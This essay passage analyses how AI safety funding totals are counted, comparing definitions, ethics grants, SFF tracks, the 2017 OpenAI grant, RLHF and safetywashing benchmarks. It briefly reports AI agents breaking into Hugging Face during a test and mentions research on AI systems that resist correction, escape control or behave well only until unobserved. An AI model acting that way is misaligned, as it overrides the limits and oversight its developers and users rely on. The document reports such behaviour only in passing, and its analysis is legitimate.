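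These counts omit political money because they start from the databases of charitable foundations, and US law bars charities from supporting candidates for office. Political money comes from companies, individuals and advocacy groups, which have no public list of grants sorted by focus area. US advocacy nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors publicly, although political action committees do report theirs to the Federal Election Commission. Even Trace's wider set of sources can therefore miss a company's gift to an advocacy group unless someone announces it.

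The table applies the four rules to the cases in this section, using only technical research for the activity rule.

| Case | Amount | Label | Purpose | Activity | All-harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's CSET grants, 2019 and 2021 | $101.92 million | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hewlett's CSET grants, 2019 to 2024 | $5.275 million | Probably not | Unclear | No | Partly |
| Coefficient grant for tests of dangerous abilities | varies | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
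| Coefficient grant for legal research on AI liability | varies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's donation to Public First Action | $20 million | No heading | Unclear | No | Yes |

Under the strict activity rule, only part of Coefficient's governance programme counts as safety funding. Grants for testing models count because testing is technical research, even when the results are for regulators. A coder who also accepted policy analysis as safety work would add CSET and the legal research, but would still have to decide whether to count campaigning, which produces no analysis.

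Anthropic's donation is "unclear" under the purpose rule because the donor builds the systems that the regulation would cover. Anthropic has argued for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which is evidence of a safety purpose. But a company may also want rules that it helped shape or that its competitors would find harder to meet. A coder can't separate these motives, just as a reader of Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI couldn't separate safety from capability research in its budget.

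The amount is small beside the rest of the field. Adding it to the Bulletin's column for 2026 would raise the total from about $1.85 billion to $1.87 billion and lower Coefficient's share from 54.0% to 53.4%. Including political money could matter much more in a year with several such gifts. It would also make neglectedness harder to measure, because opponents of AI regulation fund campaigns too, and their spending can cancel some of the effect of a donation like Anthropic's. A count of supporters' gifts alone would leave out this spending, which a donor deciding whether to give more would also want to know.

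## AI ethics and fairness grants

Some large foundations fund work on AI ethics, which deals mainly with harms that AI systems already cause. Counts of AI safety funding mostly omit this work. McAleese's definition excludes fairness, and the Bulletin has no row for Ford or MacArthur, two of the foundations that fund the field. A count that used the all-harms rule would have to include these grants.

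### The case for one broad total

People ordinarily use "safety" to mean protection from harm of any size. Car safety spending, for example, covers seat belts and warning lights as well as measures against the worst motorway pile-ups. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends this meaning for AI, calling it "The Safety Conception". On this view, AI safety includes every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and people should judge each effort on its merits. Researchers have often treated bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to safety, and the paper calls such boundaries arbitrary.

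Governments have also used "safety" in this broad sense. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) says the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination and bias under its principle of safe and effective systems. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) quotes a speech Vice President Kamala Harris gave during the UK's AI Safety Summit, in which she asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole.

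Supporters of the broad total also point out that researchers can measure present harms. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used a patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill the patient was. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software understated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Grants to find such errors address a problem already observed, so they don't have to rely on an argument about the future as grants to prevent extinction do.

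In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, criticised the priorities of the time. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harms from existing systems. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as placing the technology's risks within the wider social systems around it. For example, a purely technical test might have found nothing wrong with the hospital software, because it predicted costs well.

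Lazar and Nelson argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit "current and potential dangers". They did not ask researchers to ignore severe risks, so a coder who relied on their article to exclude catastrophic-risk grants would be misreading it.

Critics of the narrow definition also object to the people who set it. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), traced the field's central ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They argued that the field's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions reinforce one another. For example, someone may find the ideas on a forum, get career advice from the same community, and then do research that its members cite and fund.

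Their argument also applies to funding totals. McAleese looked mainly at funds connected with effective altruism, so his count was likely to show that effective-altruist donors pay for most of the field. That may be true of work on catastrophic risk, but the result is partly due to where he looked. A foundation that has spent years on algorithmic discrimination won't appear in his count, however much it gives.

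*AI Safety for Everyone*, by the researchers Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, lists practical drawbacks of tying safety to existential risk. The association may keep out researchers who care about safety but approach it differently, and it may persuade the public that safety is only about preventing the end of humanity. People who doubt that AI could be so dangerous may then resist safety measures they would otherwise support. According to Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society, participants at a workshop that Lazar helped organise noted that community advocacy groups are also missing from much AI safety work.

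Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also offer evidence about what safety researchers work on. They searched two academic databases, followed references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 by reading them. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the theoretical papers on AI systems that resist correction or escape control.

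This evidence supports a broad definition less strongly than it may seem. The search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find many papers on robustness to bad data, and it did not include "fair" or "bias". It also covered mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023 and left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. The review shows that many engineers work on making AI reliable without mentioning extinction. Whether research on discrimination belongs in the same total is a separate question, better addressed by the argument from the ordinary meaning of "safety".

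### The case for separate totals

People who prefer to exclude ethics grants from AI safety funding usually argue first that the subjects differ. Researchers who study discrimination in lending ask different questions from those who study whether a model could deceive its developers, and the two groups often publish in different places. A donor who wants to know whether enough people work on deception learns nothing from the number of people who work on lending.

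Critics have also ridiculed the broader usage. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (March 2024) quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who called the mixing of terms "totally absurd" and contrasted existential risk with the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures. His example is unfair to the ethics field, which also deals with medical care and policing. But the two kinds of harm do differ enormously in possible scale, and a single dollar total for both can't show that difference.

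A reader of McAleese's overview accepted that the fields had split, but thought that some ethics research could also reduce existential risk. Mass unemployment, autonomous weapons, political deepfakes and social media manipulation by bots could all contribute to instability, assassinations or conflict between great powers, and any of these might make a larger catastrophe more likely. The reader wondered what proportion of ethics work was useful in this way, and expected it to be hard to separate from the rest.

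McAleese replied that work on unemployment, bias and misinformation was highly valuable. He left it out because he expected those problems to be less neglected, since they are more visible and nearer in time. He also thought the possibility of existential catastrophe greatly outweighed AI's other effects, and acknowledged that this depended partly on accepting longtermism. Someone could check whether the nearer problems get more money and attention by adding up the ethics grants, but that would not settle his second reason, which depends on how much weight a person gives to future generations.

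The funders also differ, with some overlap. The Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Group, Reid Hoffman and the Hewlett Foundation funded the best-known early ethics programme, and none of them has a row in McAleese's table or the Bulletin. But Hewlett also supported CSET, and Schmidt Sciences, which does have a row in the Bulletin, supported Kasirzadeh's work on the inclusive definition.

Farquhar's total for 2017 was about $9 million. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative received $26 million over 2017 to 2022, or about $4.3 million a year if the money arrived evenly. Including one year's share would have raised Farquhar's total by almost half without adding any money for preventing catastrophe. A donor who saw only the combined figure could have concluded that the field was growing quickly enough without help.

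I think this is a good argument against publishing only a combined total, but a weaker one for reserving the name "AI safety" for catastrophic risk. McAleese's readers could have learned just as much from a total called "grants to reduce extreme risks from advanced AI", and people working on discrimination would have had no reason to complain about its title. The all-harms rule fits the usual meaning of "safety", while the purpose rule fits the question most users of these totals are asking.

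### Discounting academic research

A coder can count a fraction of a neighbouring field, based on how much its work helps with the problem of interest. Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* applies this to universities. Leech was responding to claims that AI safety was extremely neglected, including an 80,000 Hours estimate that fewer than 100 people worked on it.

He identified academic subfields whose work might make AI behave safely, even if the researchers didn't describe it as AI safety. He then estimated the amount of this work and applied a discount, because most of it had other aims. He concluded that academics' contribution was at least the same order of magnitude as that of effective altruists. He was highly confident that it was notable but had low confidence in his specific numbers, many of which were products of rough guesses.

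This differs from the apportionment used for mixed centres. A coder who counts 30% of a centre's budget is estimating that 30% of the money paid for work on AI risk. Leech's discount estimates how useful work is even though the researcher may not have had AI risk in mind. Two people could agree on what a grant paid for and still choose very different discounts.

The total depends heavily on the share of spending counted. Suppose, for illustration, that universities spend $200 million a year on relevant subfields. Counting 1% adds $2 million, counting 10% adds $20 million, and counting 50% adds $100 million, which is nearly as much as McAleese's total for 2024. The fiftyfold range fairly reflects the disagreement over what share to count.

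Leech acknowledged that the subfields weren't equally relevant and that he didn't know how to weight them. He also hadn't estimated differences in research quality, and he had defined alignment as safe behaviour, though some people also want guarantees about a system's internal motives. He worried, too, that an additional academic would probably do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe, which counts against his conclusion. A coder who took that worry seriously might have to give some research a negative weight, and no published total includes negative weights.

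Readers who replied to Leech's post disagreed about the discount. One laid out the argument that the field is less neglected than the usual quotations imply, because effective-altruist safety work is small compared with even one academic subfield and some academic work on short-term safety overlaps with long-term safety. Another would much rather have had the previous ten years of effective-altruist safety work than all the safety work done by everyone else, which in effect applies a very steep discount to the latter.

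Leech's method also gives a way to treat ethics grants without accepting the all-harms rule. A coder worried about catastrophe could count none of a grant on bias in recruitment, a small fraction of one on political deepfakes and most of one on interpretability. But each fraction would be a judgement about how much research on one problem helps with another, and there is very little data on that. I would publish such an estimate, with its range, next to a total and never include it in that total.

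### Ethics programmes and their amounts

Ethics money is difficult to compare with AI safety grants because many of the headline figures are pledges. One of the clearer cases is the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which the MIT Media Lab ran with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Its founders announced it in January 2017 as a $27 million fund, and it had received $26 million by 2022, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*. Its stated goal was to make sure that people develop and use AI in ways that support fairness, human autonomy and justice.

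Later announcements were much larger and less specific. On 1 November 2023, the day Harris spoke about the full spectrum of risk, the White House announced that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Packard, had together committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest, on subjects such as democracy and rights, workers, and transparency. The figure came without a list of grants, and it doesn't show how much the foundations would have given anyway.

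Another group of ten foundations announced Humanity AI in October 2025, promising $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. They planned to give some of the money through a pooled fund, which would make grants from 2026, and the rest directly. The total granted is therefore the pooled fund's grants plus the direct grants in each foundation's own records, excluding the foundations' payments into the pool. The pledge averages $100 million a year, but that figure shouldn't be recorded as grants made.

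| Programme | Amount | Period | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | $26 million | 2017 to 2022 | money received |
| Ten foundations' joint announcement | more than $200 million | announced November 2023 | commitment |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | five years from October 2025 | pledge |
| SFF Fairness Track | $1.8 million | 2025 | recommended grants |
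| SFF Fairness Track | $8.02 million | 2026 | recommended grants |

Adding the two large pledges to get $700 million would be a mistake, because Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Packard took part in both, and a single grant made in 2025 or later might count toward both. Some of the money would also fail the all-harms rule. For example, a grant that helps a museum explore creative uses of AI could fit Humanity AI's interest in culture without reducing any harm.

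The People-First AI Fund would mostly fail the all-harms rule too, because it aims to expand opportunity rather than reduce harm from AI. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the fund had given away $50 million before its 2026 round. The Foundation awarded $40.5 million of that in December 2025, as unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations, and the other $9.5 million later.

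### Interpretability, robustness, audits and deepfakes

Some grants are hard to assign to either field because the same work can serve both. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges that people with different priorities have clashed, but finds that the outcomes they want overlap considerably and proposes research where they overlap.

Interpretability is probably the best example. A method that reveals which features a model relies on might show that a lending model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, and a similar method might show that an AI agent recognises when someone is testing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that work now called "mechanistic interpretability" follows older research called "explainable AI". A coder who searched only for the newer name would miss relevant grants, but accepting both names would bring in projects that only explain decisions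 to customers.

Robustness research overlaps less clearly. A hospital needs image-analysis software that still works when the images come from a different machine. The developer of a general model needs safety rules that hold when a user deliberately tries to get around them. Both systems can fail on unusual inputs, but the second faces an opponent who can keep trying until something works. Research on accidental noise may therefore do little to solve the second problem, and a coder who applies the same discount to both kinds of grant assumes that research on one transfers well to the other.

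An auditor checking for discrimination compares results for different groups of people, while one checking for dangerous abilities might test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The tests have little in common, but both auditors need access to the system, independence from the company and some way to act on what they find. A grant to secure legal access for auditors could help both, though the funder's stated purpose would mention only one of those benefits.

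Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, usually appear in lists of present harms. They mostly harm individuals, for instance through fraud or sexual images made without consent. The reader who replied to McAleese was thinking instead of a convincing fake of a political leader that helps to start a conflict. A detection tool might address both uses, so the purpose rule could classify two grants for the same tool differently, as it did with SecureBio's two detection grants.

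### What the Fairness and Freedom Tracks fund

SFF has run a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track alongside its Main Track since 2024. It would be wrong to rely on the track names and classify the Fairness grants as ethics and the rest as AI safety.

SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a fair society as one in which morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances, and a free society as one in which people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. SFF created tracks for fairness and freedom because it thought political allegiances made each value hard to represent through consensus, and it wanted evaluators who strongly supported one or the other. SFF also describes serving both values as an "indispensable stepping-stone" to reducing future risks to humanity. Someone classifying grants by purpose could reasonably take that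 as evidence of a catastrophic-risk aim, even for a grant about fairness.

Each track is a panel of evaluators that can recommend any eligible applicant. Applicants may flag their work for a track, but all the panels consider them. The track totals therefore show which panel recommended the money but little about the work it funded.

SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1.8 million in grants recommended by the Fairness panel, which included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. The largest was $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, followed by $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation. The panel also recommended $170,000 each for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell. The laboratory accounts for about 9% of the panel's total, and much of the rest was for organisations that usually appear in counts of AI safety grants.

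Classifying grants by what applicants targeted gives a different total for fairness. Applications that targeted fairness, alone or together with freedom, received $14.31 million from all panels in 2025, almost eight times the Fairness panel's total. The Freedom panel recommended $13.99 million, including $1.56 million for MIRI, the research institute known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Applications that targeted freedom received only $11.82 million from all panels, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom panel's money must have gone to applications that didn't target it.

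The amounts rose sharply in 2026. According to Manifund, the Freedom Track reached $31.22 million, making it the largest part of the round, and the Fairness Track reached $8.02 million. SFF had estimated $2 million to $4 million for each specialised track. SFF's list of 2026 grants gives each recipient, amount and purpose. It does not show which track each grant came from, but it does narrow down what the tracks could have funded.

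Six recipients on the list have names that clearly suggest work on public participation, civil society, healthcare or sharing the gains from AI: the AI & Democracy Foundation, the European Center for Not-For-Profit Law, the Windfall Trust, the Civic Machines Lab in Munich and two projects at Berkeley. Together they received $994,000 from all the panels. Adding five less obvious candidates, such as the AI Objectives Institute and the ILINA Program, raises the total to about $2.6 million. Even if all of that came from the Fairness panel, two-thirds of the panel's $8.02 million would have gone to other recipients. The 2025 results suggest that much of that remainder went to AI governance and safety organisations.

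The same approach works better for the Freedom Track because the sum is larger. Seventeen recipients with no evident focus on AI, including SecureBio, two groups working on longer lifespans, and a body promoting self-governing jurisdictions, received about $7 million. Adding Oath Technologies, whose entry doesn't describe its work, brings this to roughly $10 million. If the Freedom panel had paid for all of it, about $21 million of its $31.22 million would have gone to recipients whose work appears to involve AI. These limits are based on names and short purpose lines, so they could be off by a few million dollars.

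Some of those recipients don't work on safety in the narrow sense, and the stated purpose of most of the grants is "general support." A coder should still classify each recipient separately rather than by track. Moving the whole Fairness Track into an ethics total would probably misplace several million dollars, and treating the Freedom Track as political philosophy would remove far more from the AI safety count.

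## Capability research funded as safety

Capability research makes AI systems better at doing things, and safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, but one project can do both. A system that misreads its instructions is dangerous in some settings and useless in most, so a method that makes it follow them more closely may prevent accidents and also help its developer sell it and pay for a larger one. The method also makes the system more obedient to a user who wants to do damage. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets a narrower goal for the field, "differential safety progress", which means improving a system's safety more than its other properties.

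A funder can therefore intend to reduce a risk and still bring it closer. The purpose rule counts such a grant as safety funding, while the activity rule counts it only if the coder accepts the research as safety work. A coder who went by effect would have to estimate how much safer the work made AI systems and how much sooner it brought dangerous ones, and grant records contain neither figure.

Some funders keep safety research separate from capability research. According to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences' wider AI portfolio leans towards beneficial uses and faster progress in capabilities, so Manifund counts only its $10 million for AI safety in 2025. Grants that fund both kinds of research are harder to classify.

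### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement in which it would give $10 million a year for three years in general support, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director at the time, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

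Open Philanthropy saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best combined an explicit aim of building transformative AI, leading-edge research and top staff. It expected safety researchers to need places like these to work, and it thought a leading laboratory could make concern about AI risk more respectable. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

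OpenAI's capability research was thus one of the reasons for the grant, because a laboratory that did only safety work wouldn't have offered the same influence. Open Philanthropy was paying mainly for a relationship with the whole organisation, which makes it awkward to divide the $30 million by how OpenAI's staff spent their time. If a tenth of them worked on safety, for example, that method would count only $3 million.

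Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that it mainly gave OpenAI a respected funder's endorsement as a safety project. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

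The grant looks different now because OpenAI has changed. In 2017 it was a research nonprofit. Today the nonprofit holds a large stake in one of the leading AI developers, and in July 2026 the company's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research's chief scientist helped to investigate the attack independently, and Coefficient is giving Redwood more than twice what it gave OpenAI.

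Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would matter, but it is much less clear whether the grant made OpenAI safer. Karnofsky has acknowledged that some people think the company has been bad for the world. A participant in a later discussion of the board seat said Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, though it is hard to show what any one board member changed. The same person thought OpenAI would have existed without the grant. If so, the money did little to speed up capability research, and nearly all of the grant's value depends on what Karnofsky achieved on the board.

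Someone who classifies grants by purpose can still count the full $30 million as safety funding, because the reasons for the grant in 2017 were plainly about risk. Classifying by effect could justify counting a positive amount, zero or a negative amount.

### Training on human feedback

The three years of the grant overlap with OpenAI's early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people compare or rate a model's answers, and researchers use these judgments to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers have since used the method widely to turn language models into assistants. How much of the grant paid for this work is unknown.

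One of the researchers who led OpenAI's work on training AI systems with human feedback has defended it as a first step. Many plans for aligning AI depend on people judging what a system does and training it to do more of what they approve of. These plans have deep problems, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a system might behave properly only until it has a chance to do otherwise. But in 2017 most researchers thought human ratings would cost too much for the approach to work at all, so few studied the deeper problems. Making the basic version work would remove that obstacle and supply parts for later ideas such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

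The same researcher thought the work had done little harm by speeding up capability progress, because simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. Holding it back might also have hidden how capable the models already were, leading to a more sudden jump later. The researcher roughly guessed that the work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

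A critic replied that the evidence was already available. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the critic saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between it and the older GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which the critic estimated had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. No other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, which weakened the claim that someone else would soon have done so.

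The defender and the critic disagreed mainly about why ChatGPT succeeded. The defender compared two OpenAI models released before it, one trained on highly rated examples and the next with RLHF, and judged the improvement real but modest. The defender thought the public was reacting to a free, convenient chat window and to several years of progress it hadn't noticed. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically that it looked commercially unusable. It seemed to have been trained without RLHF, but that was an outsider's guess.

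The critic and the defender disagreed less once they compared units. The critic had in mind total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. The defender was willing to accept a figure of that size, and estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT. The critic still thought this money sped up progress more than most AI investment did, perhaps three to five times as much per dollar.

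Another reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if not, it accelerated AI. The defender answered that doing something sooner has both benefits and harms, which have to be weighed against each other. By the same reasoning, people who want to count RLHF grants as safety funding can't claim the full benefit of early work while dismissing its side effects on the grounds that someone else would have done it.

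The defender didn't want every improvement in RLHF to count as alignment research, and asked for an argument that each project addresses an important failure. Coders could use that test. A grant to train systems to answer correctly where human judges can't check them would pass, but one to make a chatbot's replies more pleasant probably wouldn't, even though both would use the same method and might have similar titles.

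### Benchmarks for AI agents

Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. It gave $1,045,620 to Princeton for a test of software engineering and $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon for a test of web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do at work. It also gave $739,866 to a Berkeley team for another software-engineering test, and classified that grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The three grants total $2.33 million.

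In 2024 a critic objected that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who build agents. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the Princeton project, described his goal as building intelligent agents and was particularly interested in autonomous systems that learn from text. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded All Hands AI, which was developing an open-source agent that writes software by itself. Their work made both men experts in testing agents and gave them reasons to want better ones.

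Open Philanthropy had addressed this concern when it announced the call. A staff member said that benchmark builders often have to put some effort into a capable agent, because a poor one would make existing models look weaker than they are. The staff member expected most of the effort to go into measurement rather than raising performance. So the funder knew that some of its money would improve agents and judged the amount acceptable.

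One commenter thought the category "advancing capabilities" was too crude to decide the matter. Capability work might include some of the best and some of the worst things anyone could do, and short grant descriptions don't show which kind the recipients did. Paying someone for useful work can be sensible even if they also do harmful work, provided the funder can check the result. A benchmark is easier to check than most research because the funder can look at the finished test. The money might still subsidise the recipient's other projects, but it might also draw the recipient's attention away from them.

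The commenter worried less about giving developers a target than about the new public information, because developers would otherwise aim at another test of about the same quality, while the information had no substitute. The commenter was still mildly sceptical that the tests would help, because many projects of this kind produce something disappointing.

Evaluations, the broader class of tests that includes these benchmarks, are hard to place in a safety total. If a company promises to stop at some level of danger, both the company and regulators need to measure when it gets there. But a measurement doesn't make any system safer unless someone acts on it, so it helps to ask which decision a test could change. A company can use SecureBio's virology test to learn that a model needs stronger safeguards against misuse. A test of accounting tasks is more useful for predicting effects on jobs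 or choosing a product. Software engineering tests are in between, since an agent that writes good code could also speed up AI research, and a sudden improvement would be a reason for caution. The strongest case for counting the Princeton grant relies on this kind of warning.

### The 2024 count of technical grants

In 2024, one analyst spent a few hours on Open Philanthropy's grants database and found that evaluations dominated its technical safety grants that year. The analyst took the entries listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", set aside the policy grants, and sorted the rest into categories such as evaluations, interpretability and field-building. The analyst then combined these categories into five broader groups: empirical work, theory, forecasting and evaluation, field-building, and other. Most classifications relied on the grant's name alone, and the analyst warned that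 some were certainly wrong.

By this count, technical grants in 2024 had reached $28 million at that point, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarking, mostly from the call for agent tests. Excluding evaluations, technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. The analyst also divided the money into "direct" work that tries to make systems safer now, such as interpretability and robustness, and "investment" that might help later, such as training and evaluations, and found that most of it was investment. The analyst worried that the field would learn a great deal about when dangerous systems appear without preventing anyone from building them.

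The fall was probably real but smaller than 83%. Only about $9 million of the $28 million went to research other than evaluations, so the projection assumed that most of the year's grants were already in the database, which Open Philanthropy updates late. Berger put technical research funding for the whole of 2024 at roughly $50 million. If evaluations stayed at $19 million, other research would have received about $31 million, half the 2022 figure. If evaluations kept their 68% share, other research would have received $16 million, a fall of 74%. These estimates assume that Berger and the analyst defined technical research the same way, which they may not have done.

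The analyst counted only grants under one heading, which left out the large share of training money that Open Philanthropy filed under capacity building. The count therefore understates "investment", and the true balance may have tilted further away from direct research than the analyst reported. Relying on titles also made general support for research laboratories hard to classify.

Spending has since grown sharply. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. These figures include security and field-building, so they aren't directly comparable with the analyst's, but individual grants show that funding for direct work has recovered. The $160 million for Resolution, the new alignment organisation, is nearly fifteen times the analyst's projection for all non-evaluation research in 2024. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, worked on RLHF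 and debate at OpenAI. Coefficient's grant to Redwood supports research on controlling AI systems that may not share their developers' aims. The $68 million over three years for Epoch, which will partly fund more benchmarking, would count as evaluation and forecasting.

Other laboratories have grown too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports 2025 commitments that will pay for a larger technical research team and field-building. The funders include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET. CSET is itself a large Open Philanthropy grantee, so a coder could count some of this money twice. Nobody has published an updated split between evaluations and other technical work.

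### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to decide which research counts as safety by measurement rather than argument. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most between models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

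They then arranged each safety benchmark's scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated their Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 100% if the two measures put the models in the same order, 0% if the orders are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation gave the researchers little information that a capability test wouldn't. They called correlations below 40% low.

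| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | graduate-level questions, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
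| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could improve its scores on those by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which the study calls "safetywashing". The study also warns that researchers may describe capability work in terms of safety to appeal to grantmakers. The table is also relevant to the dispute over RLHF. MT-Bench measures the kind of human preference that RLHF trains models to satisfy, and its scores tracked capability nearly as closely as TruthfulQA's did. RLHF research could still have safety value, because it might help prevent failures that a preference score misses.

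Calibration can appear closely tied to accuracy or mostly separate from it, depending on the metric. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. It can work well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but across different models it mostly reflects accuracy.

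The study has limits as a guide to grants. It left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden "trojan" behaviour because those areas lacked established benchmarks. A low correlation with capability shows that a benchmark measures something else, but doesn't show that it measures safety well. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include Llama 3 70B, which newer systems have long since overtaken. A safety property that correlates highly with capability can still be important, but the researchers argued that if it improves anyway as models grow, safety researchers may do more good elsewhere.

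Later work supports the suspicion about labels but complicates it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. An accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, so a better score may partly reflect better reasoning. Developers often publish this score as their only bias result.

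*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which has a maximum of 1. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge *p* is 0.527, so such a model scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models in the comparison. How strongly R-Judge scores correlated with capability depended on the metric. Balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with a general-knowledge test, but the rate of correctly recognising safe records had a correlation of only 0.16.

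The same audit shows that correlations measured on a small set of models can be unreliable. Across seven models, recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed to trade off against refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

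Other reviews disagree about whether more capable agents are safer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability more than general progress would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds early signs in several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

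### Using correlations to code grants

A coder could try turning the Ren study into a rule that counts a grant as capability research if the project measures its success with a benchmark that closely tracks capability. The rule is attractive because it needs no judgement about the funder's motives, and a grantee couldn't avoid the capability label by adding a paragraph about catastrophic risk.

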